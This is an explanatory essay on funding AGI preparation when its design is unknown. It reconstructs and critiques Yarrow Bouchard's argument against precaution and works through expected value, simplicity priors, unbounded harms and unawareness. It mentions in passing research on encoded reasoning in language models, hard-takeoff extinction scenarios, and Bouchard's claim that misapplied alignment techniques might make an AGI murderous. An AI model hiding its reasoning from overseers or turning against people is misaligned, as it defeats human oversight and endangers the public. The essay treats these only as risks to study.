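# Deciding what to do about artificial general intelligence when no one knows how it will be built

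## The rival theories of AGI and the argument that precaution cannot help

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers have pursued it under various names since the 1950s, and they still disagree about what sort of machine it will be. A theory of AGI is a claim about which design or research path will produce general intelligence, such as enlarging today's language models or copying a human brain into software. Several such theories have serious backers, and all of them may be wrong.

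A funder, meaning anyone who must divide limited money or effort among ways to prepare for AGI (a foundation, a government, a researcher with limited working years), has to choose before scientists have settled how it will be built. One familiar answer is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for acting against serious harm before the harm has been scientifically established. In late 2025 the Canadian writer Yarrow Bouchard argued on the EA Forum that this principle fails for AGI and that only basic science is still worth funding. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good, and whose donors have put large sums into AI safety.

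Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) requires a system that thinks, plans and learns as people do. It must be at least as reliable and data-efficient as a person (if a person can learn something from one example, so must the machine), and equally able to handle new situations and produce original ideas. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected in a comment on the post that this bar is too high, because a machine could automate all human labour while learning less efficiently than people do. If Sempere is right, a system could fail Bouchard's test and still do the harm a funder worries about, so a looser definition based on the work a system can do is better for deciding what to prepare for.

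### The candidates

The best-funded theory is that current large models will become AGI once they are scaled up with more computing power, trained better, and given additions such as tools and longer memory. These models are neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. They first learn to predict text and other data, then improve by trial and error on tasks that yield a reward. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead this work in 2026, and Chinese laboratories such as Moonshot and DeepSeek take the same approach.

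Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models will not lead to AGI and published a different design in 2022. Its main component is a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next in an abstract summary of a scene, without predicting every pixel. The system plans by simulating actions in that model and choosing the sequence it predicts will best meet its objectives. LeCun left Meta and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, to build such systems.

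Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of learning by trial, error and reward), set out the Alberta Plan with colleagues in the same year. The agent they describe would never finish training. It would keep learning from its own experience, predict its future sensations and rewards, and gradually build a model to plan with. Sutton and collaborators at the University of Alberta and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute are pursuing the plan. As far as Bouchard can tell, the plan is incompatible with LeCun's.

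Other designs start from how the brain appears to work. Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the company Numenta, proposed the Thousand Brains theory, which holds that the cortex consists of many thousands of similar columns. In this theory, each column learns its own models of objects through sensing and movement, and the columns settle on an answer by something like a vote. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of Numenta, writes open-source software based on the theory.

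Program synthesis searches for a short computer program that reproduces a handful of examples. Its advocates expect this method to learn from little data, as people do, because a short program that fits three examples will often fit a fourth. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, founded the laboratory Ndea with Mike Knoop in 2025 to combine program synthesis with deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks.

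Whole brain emulation would copy intelligence without first explaining how it works, by scanning a brain in enough detail to simulate its cells and their connections. Neuroscientists do most of the relevant work. The FlyWire consortium, for example, published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. A few small companies, such as Eon Systems, aim to build emulations. It is uncertain what a scan would have to capture. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, of whom 70.5% agreed that long-term memories are maintained mainly by the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The respondents showed no clear consensus on which physical features, or which scale of detail, are critical.

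More than one of the six theories could lead to AGI, and several overlap, so a funder cares less about which is true than about which path gets there first. The theories also differ in how much there is to study today. A safety researcher who believes in scaling can already run experiments on a commercial model, while one who believes in human brain emulation has no such system to test and will not have one for a long time.

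### Trains, weddings and expected value

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, uses three basic terms for problems of this kind. Suppose a guest travelling to a wedding can take an early train or a late one. Those are the *options*. The *states* are the facts that the guest neither controls nor knows, here whether the line runs normally or breaks down. Each option paired with each state gives an *outcome*, and the guest gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is. Taking the early train means losing a free morning, say −2, whatever happens on the line. Taking the late train counts as 0 if the line runs normally and −50 if it breaks down, because the guest then misses the ceremony.

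A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, treated as a probability. The *expected value* of an option is what one gets by multiplying the value of each outcome by the credence in its state, and adding up:

EV(option) = Σ credence(state) × value(option, state)

If the guest's credence in a breakdown is 0.1, the early train has an expected value of −2 and the late train has 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−50) = −5. The guest should take the early train, even though the late one would be fine nine times in ten. The two options have equal expected value at a credence of 0.04.

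The philosopher Richard Y Chappell made the ordinary case for precaution about AGI in a comment under Bouchard's (2025) *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*. Chappell wrote that decisions should turn on whether the chance of imminent AGI is high enough to warrant precautionary measures, and that it can be reasonable to think it is even if AGI then fails to arrive. Aviation safety measures and home insurance are likewise reasonable even though most planes land safely and most houses don't burn down.

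If the guest cannot assign a credence to a breakdown, the guest cannot do the calculation. An incomplete list of states is worse, because the early train, which seems the cautious choice, might be the one that strands its passengers. A funder's options are grants and policies, and the states are theories of AGI combined with facts such as how suddenly it arrives. If Bouchard is right, the funder lacks both the credences and the full list of states. The funder often lacks the values too, because nobody can say how well a safety measure would work on a machine of unknown design.

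### Five premises

Bouchard does not dispute Chappell's general principle. Chappell asked whether she was presupposing that people should picture the likeliest future and ignore other credible possibilities with higher stakes, and Bouchard answered no, of course not. Her complaint is that precaution requires knowledge that nobody has. She never set out the reasoning in one place (she called it a complex, multi-part argument and gave only its main points), but her posts and comments between October and December 2025 supply five premises and a conclusion:

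1. The theories of AGI that might be true are very many, perhaps infinitely many.
2. No one can cogently assign them probabilities.
3. Whether AGI is dangerous, when it will come and what would help all depend on which theory is true.
4. A measure built on the wrong theory may do nothing, or may make things worse.
5. Waiting costs little, because work done when people understand how to build AGI will be worth far more than work done now.
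6. Therefore precaution gives a funder no reason to pay for anything beyond basic science.

The number of possibilities in premise 1 grew as the discussion went on. In October Bouchard listed five approaches, all those on the list above except scaling, and added that all of them might be wrong. By December she was writing that the possibilities were "far too large to prepare for them all", and that people probably cannot even imagine most of them. In another exchange she allowed that the number relevant to decisions might be a hundred, a thousand, a million or infinity. The argument works only if the number is large, because a funder could work through six theories one at a time, with a modest grant for each.

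To support premise 2, Bouchard borrows the physicist David Deutsch's point that predicting the content of a future scientific discovery would require making the discovery. She concludes that guessing at probabilities for the content of new science is nearly pointless, especially given what else people could do with the time.

The argument depends heavily on premise 3. If some danger or remedy were the same under every theory, a funder could act on it without knowing which theory was true, and it would no longer matter how many theories there were or whether anyone could assign them probabilities. Bouchard supports the premise by naming three things that useful preparation depends on: the speed of takeoff (how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it), the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend), and the scientific paradigm behind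 the machine. These examples are plausible, but they fall well short of showing that everything a funder might do depends on the theory.

For premise 4, Bouchard suggested that alignment techniques designed under today's wrong theory might make an otherwise benevolent AGI murderous under the correct one, or might simply not apply. She did not describe how a technique could make an AGI murderous, but held that whoever proposes a measure must also argue that it would not backfire.

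Bouchard illustrated premise 5 with the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to AI safety. If researchers understand much better how to build AGI in five, ten or fifteen years, Bouchard wrote, a single $1 million grant at that point might produce more useful knowledge about safety than Moskovitz's entire net worth would produce today. Bouchard stated the general claim without hedging, writing that the benefits of investing at higher levels of knowledge "totally overwhelm" those of investing at lower ones.

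Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Funders also pay for basic science without knowing which theory is correct, so premise 4 applies to it too. Bouchard's advice needs a further premise, that basic science helps, or at least does no harm, whichever theory is true. Nobody in the discussion stated this premise, and it is far from obvious. Bouchard hoped that technical understanding would, among other benefits, give a better sense of what research to fund "in order to advance fundamental AI capabilities". If AGI is dangerous, advancing capabilities may bring the danger closer.

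### Two scenarios

Bouchard put the problem most concretely in a comment of 22 October 2025, as a pair of possible futures.

In Scenario A, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, are right that aligning an AI much more capable than people is extremely difficult and that failure would probably mean human extinction. AGI in this scenario combines deep learning with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programmers write knowledge as explicit rules and symbols. It undergoes a hard takeoff, passing very suddenly from human level to far beyond it.

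In Scenario B, the MIRI view is false and whole brain emulation is the fastest path to AGI. Scientists emulate a mouse brain around 2065 and a human brain around 2125. Over the following forty years, to 2165, the emulations gradually become world champions at every task, as DeepMind's program AlphaGo did at the board game Go. Bouchard took the mouse and human dates from the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, and described them as real guesses from experts. She added the last forty years herself.

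In October she asked whether any course of action is strongly defensible for someone who does not know whether A or B is true, must consider many other scenarios, and cannot cogently assign probabilities to any of them. She called this "a very tall order", especially since the defence would have to cover the risk of making things worse, and said she would be impressed if someone managed it. She was posing a challenge, and was not yet claiming that precaution is the wrong way to think.

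Scenarios A and B alone make a weaker case that precaution cannot help than they seem to, because a funder who faced only these two would have a fairly easy choice. B leaves about a century to prepare, while A leaves little or no time once the takeoff begins. As with the wedding guest, the two possible mistakes are unequal, since preparing for A now wastes some money if B is true, but neglecting A is catastrophic if A is true. The difficulty has to come from the "many other" scenarios, or from some real damage that preparing for A would do in B, which Bouchard did not describe.

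The comparison also conflates design, speed and the difficulty of alignment, all of which differ between A and B. Only the design is a theory of AGI in the strict sense. Bouchard stipulates that the MIRI view holds in A and fails in B, but this doesn't follow from A's use of deep learning with symbols or B's use of emulation. The danger therefore differs between the scenarios only by stipulation, and the story gives a reader who doubts premise 3 no new reason to accept it.

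### Ten billion dollars against the end of the universe

In Bouchard's other thought experiment, which does not involve AI, people worry that the universe might spontaneously end for reasons of fundamental physics, and they suspect they could do something to prevent it. They would want to know whether the universe is in danger, how soon, and what to do. To answer any of these questions, they would need to know which fundamental theory of physics is correct.

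The leading candidate is string theory, in which the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings. It has half a dozen competing versions, which together contain 10^500, 10^272,000, or perhaps infinitely many variations that could describe our universe. Nobody knows which variation is right. Many physicists think string theory is a poor idea; some of them offer rival theories, and others say that nobody knows the answer yet. How should someone with a budget of $10 billion to reduce this existential risk (a risk to the survival or the whole future of humanity) spend it?

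Bouchard could see no way to spend the $10 billion except on the same physics research that already gets funding, because people can learn whether there is a danger, when to worry and what to do only by working out the basic science. Calling the problem an existential risk therefore does not change what to do. She thinks that for AGI too, "doing basic science" and "mitigating existential risk" are the same thing unless one makes very specific assumptions about which theory of AGI is correct, and she does not think anyone can justify those assumptions.

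This is persuasive as a story about physics, though not quite complete even there. When physicists asked whether a particle collider could set off a collapse of this kind, they answered without a final theory, by pointing out that cosmic rays have been colliding at higher energies for billions of years and the universe is still here. The argument covered only one possible trigger, but it held whichever theory on the list was correct.

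The comparison with AGI is weaker because people would have to build AGI, whereas the danger in Bouchard's story, the end of the universe, lies in nature. Physicists only discover that danger, and their research does not bring it nearer. The builders of AGI choose its design, and other people can regulate, pay or stop them. Much of the research that reveals which theory of AGI is correct also makes AGI possible. In the physics story a funder can influence only what people know, but with AGI a funder can also influence the builders.

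### Is "just do science" consistent advice?

The most searching reply came from a commenter who was almost certainly David Mathers, a forecaster at the Forecasting Research Institute with a doctorate in philosophy. Bouchard said the commenter had written the top comment on *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* (Bouchard, 2025), and that comment is by Mathers. Mathers found much of her position reasonable and thought it depended on hard questions in decision theory about what to do when prediction is poor, but had trouble working out what she wanted funders to do differently.

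Mathers looked up the seven latest AI safety and governance grants from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give. One paid for a joint project by METR, which tests AI models, and the research institute RAND on new ways to assess AI systems for risky capabilities. Another paid for a University of Maryland study of encoded reasoning in language models. Others funded misalignment research in Cambridge and secure facilities for evaluating models, and the rest went to training workshops and governance. None of the seven funded forecasting, which Bouchard had been attacking. Of the twenty most recent grants, seven were for university research. Mathers had no idea whether Bouchard would think this was good or bad.

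Bouchard answered that the grants were mostly bad if the goal was to do something useful about AGI. There were at least five proposed pathways to it, and the grants were relevant to one at most. Bouchard asked why not just do science instead.

But Mathers replied that, governance aside, much of it *is* science, and that experiments on existing AI seem a sensible way for a funder to get a better general understanding of AI. Mathers also asked why "do science" should help anyone prepare for AGI if current models are so unlike AGI that studying them reveals nothing about it.

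Bouchard responded that she doubted anyone would know meaningfully more about AGI today if funders had put 100 or 1,000 times as much money into research on symbolic AI thirty years ago. The example is good, but it also weakens her own case. Research on symbolic AI was basic science, done by people who thought they were finding out how intelligence works. If a thousandfold increase in it would have taught them next to nothing about AGI, then basic science can be wasted on a wrong theory just as safety research can.

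Her advice is better read as distinguishing two kinds of research, which makes it consistent. Safety research on current models assumes that one theory is right. Basic science, or some of it, helps people find out which theory is right, and so reduces the ignorance that premises 1 and 2 describe. On this reading, the complaint about the Maryland study would be that its results do not help decide between the theories of LeCun, Sutton and Hawkins. A funder can apply the distinction to a grant by asking whether the research would help show which theory is right.

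It does not remove the original difficulty, though, because somebody still has to decide which basic science to fund. A foundation with $10 billion for the science of intelligence must choose between LeCun's programme, Sutton's, Hawkins's, the mapping of mouse brains and many other projects, and by premise 2 it has no probabilities to guide the choice. It would presumably spread the money around, and Bouchard does regret that unusual ideas in fundamental AI research struggle to get funding. But if spreading money over several theories is a sound response to ignorance in basic science, she needs to explain why it is unsound in safety. Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher in Boston who studies the algorithms of the brain, has already done a little safety work of this kind. Soon after LeCun published the 2022 design, Byrnes wrote a response arguing that it had an unsolved alignment problem,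 and he has kept working on that problem without being convinced that the design leads to AGI.

Mathers also complained that Bouchard kept switching between two positions. The first was that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and ordinary AI science is the best preparation in case it comes. The second was that AGI is known to be far off, so preparing now is pointless, though there may be other reasons to do the science. Bouchard's estimates support the complaint, since they are very precise for a technology whose nature is supposed to be unknowable. She put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%, with upwards of 95% confidence, and in December she gave much less than 0.05% for the next decade. These estimates rested partly on her claim in November 2025 that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. Mathers offered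 a small counterexample in the comments. Anthropic's model Claude had raised a clever objection to an idea Mathers once had for a philosophy paper, and Mathers was fairly sure, though not certain, that the objection appeared nowhere in the literature.

Byrnes, who did not discuss the advice to "just do science", had made a similar point in October under Bouchard's first post. Bouchard had called it extremely unlikely that a new approach to AI could go from conception to AGI within seven years. Byrnes replied that if her view was that nobody can know how long such things take, that was no reason to believe the claim, and something nearer 50–50 would be a more natural starting point. Bouchard conceded that she was relying on an intuition from watching the field. She offered three comparisons, but said that perhaps none of them was apt: seven years for language models from 2018 to 2025, 41 years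 from the invention of backpropagation (the standard method for training neural networks) to its breakthrough in image recognition, and 73 years from the first model of a neural network to AlphaGo.

The two positions can be reconciled only for designs that people know about. A person may have no idea which of six unfinished designs will succeed and still be confident that none of them will be finished by 2032. Byrnes asked how anyone could know that the successful approach had not already existed for ten years or more, making progress in papers that almost nobody reads. "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?" Bouchard replied. Her answer follows from premise 1, but it is a serious problem for premise 5. If nobody has noticed or imagined most of the possible theories, then nobody knows how close they are to working, and a funder who waits for the science may not learn how AGI works until about the time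 someone builds it.

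## How large the set of theories is and whether its size matters

Bouchard gave two illustrations of how many theories of AGI there might be, and called both ridiculous. In one, 100 bits of information are enough to state the correct theory, which Bouchard said leaves 10,000 possible theories. A bit is the answer to one yes/no question, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, and 100 bits allow 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30. Bouchard's figure of 10,000 is 100 squared, which 14 bits are enough to exceed. A billion people each reading one theory a second would need about 40 trillion years to read all 2^100.

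The corrected figure strengthens premise 1 less than it appears to, because it is a count of strings of symbols, and most strings of 100 bits don't state a theory of anything. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, enough for only a short phrase such as "scale it up."

In the other illustration, somebody pays a very large number of experts to spend a year describing as many distinct and at least somewhat credible theories as they can, then merges those that are similar enough. Bouchard wondered whether this would leave a handful of theories, dozens, hundreds or thousands. This is a better way to count because an expert has found each theory credible and the near-duplicates are gone. It requires deciding what counts as "similar enough", which for a funder is a practical question.

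### Theories that lead to the same choice

Two theories are alike for a funder's purposes if each of the funder's options would turn out equally well under both. The funder can then treat them as one state. In the expected value formula, the terms for a group of such theories collapse into one:

Σ credence(theory) × value(option, theory) = credence(group) × value(option, group)

It makes no difference whether the group contains three theories or 10^30.

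Suppose a funder cares about three yes/no questions. Does the first AGI need very large computing power? Does it arrive suddenly? Can people work out what it is aiming at from its internal workings? There are eight possible sets of answers, so every theory, including those nobody has stated, falls into one of eight classes. Scaling belongs in a class where the first AGI needs very large computing power, and whole brain emulation probably does too. The two designs have almost nothing else in common, but a scheme to keep track of large data centres would be relevant to both.

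The funder may not need credences for all eight classes. Suppose the data-centre scheme costs 1, prevents harm worth 20 if the first AGI needs very large computing power, and does nothing otherwise. It is worth paying for if the funder's credence in that answer is above 0.05, whatever the answers to the other two questions. A method of inspection that takes months to carry out is harder to judge, because it helps only if people can inspect the AGI and the AGI arrives gradually. The funder therefore needs a credence in that combination. Premise 2 concerns whether anyone can defend such credences.

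A state can also be defined in a way that groups theories together. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010), an economic theory of how beliefs change when people discover new possibilities, defines a state by the outcome each option would lead to. A funder with three options and four outcomes worth telling apart then has 4^3 = 64 states, even if there are infinitely many theories of AGI. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson similarly suggest, though informally, that people should try to account for the ways the world might be in at least as much detail as their purposes require.

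Grouping fails when theories in the same class differ in some further way that changes how well a measure works. For example, the data-centre scheme might help against one design but drive the builders of another into secrecy. The funder then has to ask a fourth question, which makes sixteen classes. Ten relevant questions make 1,024 classes, and a hundred make 2^100, the number the funder was trying to avoid. So premise 1 has to be a claim about how many features of AGI matter to the choice. The scientific paradigm, one of the features Bouchard named, could raise a great many further questions, and it raises more for some measures than for others. A technique for correcting the goals of one kind of neural network may depend on dozens of design details, while a rule about data centres depends on few.

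A harder case is a relevant question that nobody thinks to ask. Karni and Vierø describe doctors in Panama, during the French attempt to build the canal, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever but had no idea they were connected. However carefully they sorted the possibilities by the questions they could think of, they would have grouped worlds where the bowls were harmless with worlds where the bowls spread disease.

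### Weights for an endless list

If the list of theories is infinite, a funder cannot give them all equal credence, because the credences must add up to 1. Any equal credence above zero, however small, would make the total infinite, and a credence of zero would make the total zero. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti was willing to accept equal credences of zero in such cases, but only by giving up the rule that the probability of an infinite collection of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities.

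An infinite number of theories does not by itself make a choice impossible. If the funder's credences add up to 1, at most 100 theories can have a credence of 0.01 or more, and at most 1,000 can have 0.001 or more. Some finite list of theories must therefore account for 99% of the total, with infinitely many others sharing the last 1%. But that list may be very long, and the arithmetic doesn't show which theories are on it.

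The best-known way to make the weights fall off is to favour simple theories. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964 as a general method of prediction. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) traces it to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham, who advised choosing the simplest. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the conventional formula, which gives a hypothesis the weight 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Ten extra bits cut the weight to about a thousandth. The weights never add up to more than 1, because no allowed program is the beginning of another. If each bit is chosen by a coin toss, the chance of getting a particular K-bit program is 2^−K, and no sequence of tosses can produce two allowed programs.

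However, K depends on the programming language. Its values in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. Enough data makes this difference unimportant, but nobody has that much data on how AGI comes about, so the choice of language matters a good deal. A difference of 20 bits changes a theory's weight by a factor of about a million. A language with a one-word command for "neural network" makes scaling a very short theory, and one with a one-word command for "cortical column" does the same for Hawkins's theory.

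Simplicity is also an odd basis for choosing between theories of AGI. Ockham's maxim helps people choose between explanations of what they observe, but a theory of AGI is partly a forecast of what engineers will finish first, and the simplest design to describe may not be the easiest to build. For example, Hutter can define AIXI, an ideal intelligent agent based on Solomonoff's method, in one line, but no computer can run it exactly.

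### Harms without a limit

Even when the weights fall off, the expected value may not exist. Number the theories 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give theory n a credence of 1/2^n, so that the credences add up to 1. Suppose the harm under theory n is 3^n. The expected harm is

(1/2 × 3) + (1/4 × 9) + (1/8 × 27) + … = 1.5 + 2.25 + 3.375 + …

The terms keep growing, so the sum is infinite. It stays infinite whether a grant halves the harm under every theory or accomplishes nothing, so we can't distinguish the two grants by their expected value.

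If no harm can exceed 1,000, the first six theories contribute about 31.2 to the expected harm and all the others together contribute 1,000/64, or about 15.6, for a total of about 46.8. The expected harm can also be finite without a cap, as long as the harms grow slowly enough compared with how fast the credences shrink. If the harms grow as 1.5^n, for example, the sum is exactly 3.

Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that making the credences shrink faster does not solve the problem in the 3^n case for an agent that reasons in Solomonoff's way. Such an agent gives some positive credence to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and those credences never fall below some positive computable function. If its utility function (the rule that gives each outcome a number) is computable and unbounded, the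 expected utility of any action it has not yet tried is undefined.

The proof relies on a function, B, that grows too fast for any computer to calculate. B(j) is the largest output among those of the first j programs on a list that finish running. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often, because the list includes programs that compute the function and then output something larger. For each program that finishes, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen, and on which the untried action has a utility whose absolute value is at least that program's output. The lower bound on the credences shrinks at a computable rate, so B is infinitely often large enough to offset it. Each term of the sum is a credence multiplied by a utility, so infinitely many terms have an absolute value of at least 1, and the sum does not converge.

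De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and suggested ways to avoid it. Perhaps the simplest is to limit utility. Another, which suits a funder well, is to consider fewer hypotheses. The proof relies on hypotheses in which the world behaves exactly as observed until the agent tries something new, and then produces an outcome whose size depends on the output of an arbitrary program. None of the theories of AGI described so far is like that, and a funder can leave such hypotheses out without losing anything of practical use.

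Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, found a related contradiction without assuming a utility function. The argument starts with an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, and a lottery that gives the lowest prize with probability 1/2, the next with 1/4, the next with 1/8 and so on. Replacing any prize with a coin toss between the lowest prize and the next one up is an improvement, so replacing them all should produce a better lottery. But the new lottery gives every prize with the same probability as the original, so the lottery would be better than itself. A commenter replied that unlimited values are basically fine as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough, as in the 1.5^n example. This seems right for a funder with a restricted list of theories, though by de Blanc's theorem it fails for anyone who keeps every computable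 hypothesis.

Setting a limit on how bad the harms can be also creates a problem. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket offers 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Someone who sets an upper limit on value can refuse at some point, but must accept that beyond it no larger prize would justify even a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas especially doubt that there is a limit to badness, since additional years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. A funder who treats human extinction as the worst possible result faces the same objection from anyone who fears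 suffering on a vast scale.

A very high cap makes the sum finite, but the sum is still uncomfortable to rely on. Raising the cap in the earlier example from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases the expected harm from 47 to about 630. More than a third of the new total comes from theories whose combined credence is 1 in 4,096.

This is a difficulty for expected value, but it doesn't help Bouchard's argument much. The difficulty comes from unlimited harms, since infinitely many theories with capped harms cause no trouble. And where expected value is undefined, it is undefined for basic science too, so it gives a funder no reason to prefer basic science to anything else.

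### Theories no one has thought of

The theories discussed so far could all be put on a list, even if an endless one. Bouchard also holds that people probably cannot imagine most of the possibilities. Failing to have a possibility in mind at all is called *unawareness*, and it differs from thinking the possibility improbable. A funder who gives a theory a credence of 0.001 can still work out what a grant would do if it were true, but cannot do this for a theory they have never thought of. Karni and Vierø give the example of Columbus, who presumably considered sinking, turning back, losing some ships or reaching India, but could not have considered discovering a new continent.

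People can know that they are unaware of something without knowing what it is. The usual way to represent this is a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the theories listed so far is true. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add an outcome that means "none of the above" to their model. With two options and two known outcomes, this gives 3^2 = 9 states, of which the person can fully describe four. If the person discovers a third outcome, there are 4^2 = 16 states, of which they can fully describe nine. The number of states they cannot fully describe rises from five to seven, even though they have learned something.

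In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford gave the best-known reason to take the catch-all seriously. He argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin explained heredity by supposing that each part of the body throws off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might instead resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. The later biologist August Weismann thought that an embryo's cells become different by receiving different portions of the hereditary material, and did not consider that each cell might keep the whole set and use part of it. If scientists this good missed such alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too. Critics reply that many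 more people are now looking for alternatives.

Stanford's argument carries over to AGI only in part. The theories Darwin and Weismann missed were rivals to their own, and only one of the rivals could be right. More than one AGI design could work, so the question is which will be built first. There were surely workable aircraft designs that nobody had imagined in 1902, but someone preparing for powered flight needed to know about the one that would fly first. For the catch-all to be true of AGI, somebody has to think of the missing design and build it before anyone already working on the others succeeds.

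### When a new theory turns up

If somebody publishes a seventh theory, ordinary Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, offers no way to add it, because it works by ruling possibilities out. Under Karni and Vierø's *reverse Bayesianism*, the credences in all the old possibilities shrink by the same proportion to make room for the new one. For example, a funder who has not thought of a catch-all might have a credence of 0.6 in scaling, 0.2 in LeCun's design and 0.2 in brain emulation. If the funder assigns 0.1 to the new theory, the old credences drop to 0.54, 0.18 and 0.18, and scaling remains three times as likely as either of the other two old theories. Keeping these proportions fixed does not determine how much credence the new theory should have.

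Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the old proportions between theories' probabilities need not hold after a new theory is added. For example, a new theory might explain the successes of language models without implying that larger ones will become AGI. Much of the support for scaling came from those successes, but none of the support for brain emulation did, so scaling should lose more probability. Steele and Stefánsson defend a more restricted principle, which keeps the proportion between two old theories only when the new one has no bearing on how they compare.

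In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) separates two steps. People first revise their view of what is possible, then extend their credences to it. With AGI the first step can be harder. If someone proposes combining language models with explicit rules, a funder has to decide whether this is a seventh theory or a version of scaling before moving any credence. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism and its use of catch-alls, and thinks that people who become aware of something new are learning to make finer distinctions. On this view, a funder with 0.3 on the catch-all could move 0.1 of it to the new theory and leave the other credences unchanged.

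A discovery may also change credences more than any of these rules suggest. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow for discoveries that eliminate old possibilities, and Schipper (2025) shows that someone who is even slightly unsure of their credences may abandon all of them when they become aware of something new. Hardly any funder is completely sure of their credences about AGI, so it would be unwise to make a grant that is worthwhile only if the proportions between today's credences stay the same.

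### How much weight the catch-all deserves

The number of theories depends first on how finely the list divides them. A list drawn up in 1990 would have included neural networks but not the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. If scaling succeeds, a 1990 list of broad approaches needed almost no catch-all, while a list of exact designs needed a catch-all for nearly everything. A funder should list theories only as finely as the choice requires, and for a decision about data centres, "neural networks that need a great deal of computing power" is probably specific enough.

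The catch-all's share of the credence also depends on when AGI arrives. A design no one has imagined yet has little time to be invented and built if AGI arrives by 2030 and plenty if it arrives in 2125, so the catch-all should get a small share of the credence in early AGI and possibly most of the credence in late AGI. Byrnes's point about obscure papers limits how small the early share can be, because a design missing from the funder's list may already have had years of work. But the funder can reduce this gap in their own knowledge by reading and asking around.

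According to *Beyond Uncertainty*, people apparently learn from experience to recognise when they are more or less likely to be missing something. Missing something seems more likely in a field whose experts still disagree about what intelligence is, so the catch-all deserves more weight there than in bridge building. Discoveries can raise or lower that weight. Karni and Vierø point out that each newly explored region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas the discoveries of relativity and the structure of DNA made people feel more ignorant than before.

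Bouchard's imaginary survey could yield a numerical estimate of how much it had missed. The statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing showed that the chance that the next item will be of a new kind is roughly the share of items in the sample whose kind has appeared only once. If experts sent in 1,000 descriptions and 150 of them matched no other, the next description would have about a 15% chance of containing a theory new to the list. This estimate would cover only theories that experts can think of, whether or not they would work, and would miss any that nobody can yet imagine. It would still be better evidence than a guess, and a funder could pay for such a survey.

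A funder may not need to fix the catch-all's weight precisely. Wyeth and Hutter address a similar problem in Solomonoff's method, where some hypotheses stop making predictions at some point, so the credences in what comes next add up to less than 1. Some earlier work treats the missing credence as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance, which could belong to any of the possible continuations, and add that this does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Similarly, suppose a funder has a credence of 0.3 in the catch-all and 0.7 in listed theories, including 0.5 in theories that need very large computing power. The credence that the first AGI needs such power then lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Even the lower figure is ten times what the data-centre scheme required. Harm from the scheme under unlisted theories could still reverse the result, but it would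 have to average more than 30 across the whole catch-all, compared with the scheme's intended benefit of 20.

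## Whether theories of AGI can be given probabilities

The funder in the last example had a credence of 0.5 in theories under which the first AGI needs a very large amount of computing power. That figure was made up for the arithmetic, and according to premise 2 nobody could defend it or any other figure. If so, the funder cannot even say that the credence is above 0.05, which is all the data-centre scheme required.

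### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they can't. Roulette is an example of risk. John Maynard Keynes later wrote "We simply do not know" about uncertain matters such as the price of copper in twenty years' time and the prospect of a European war.

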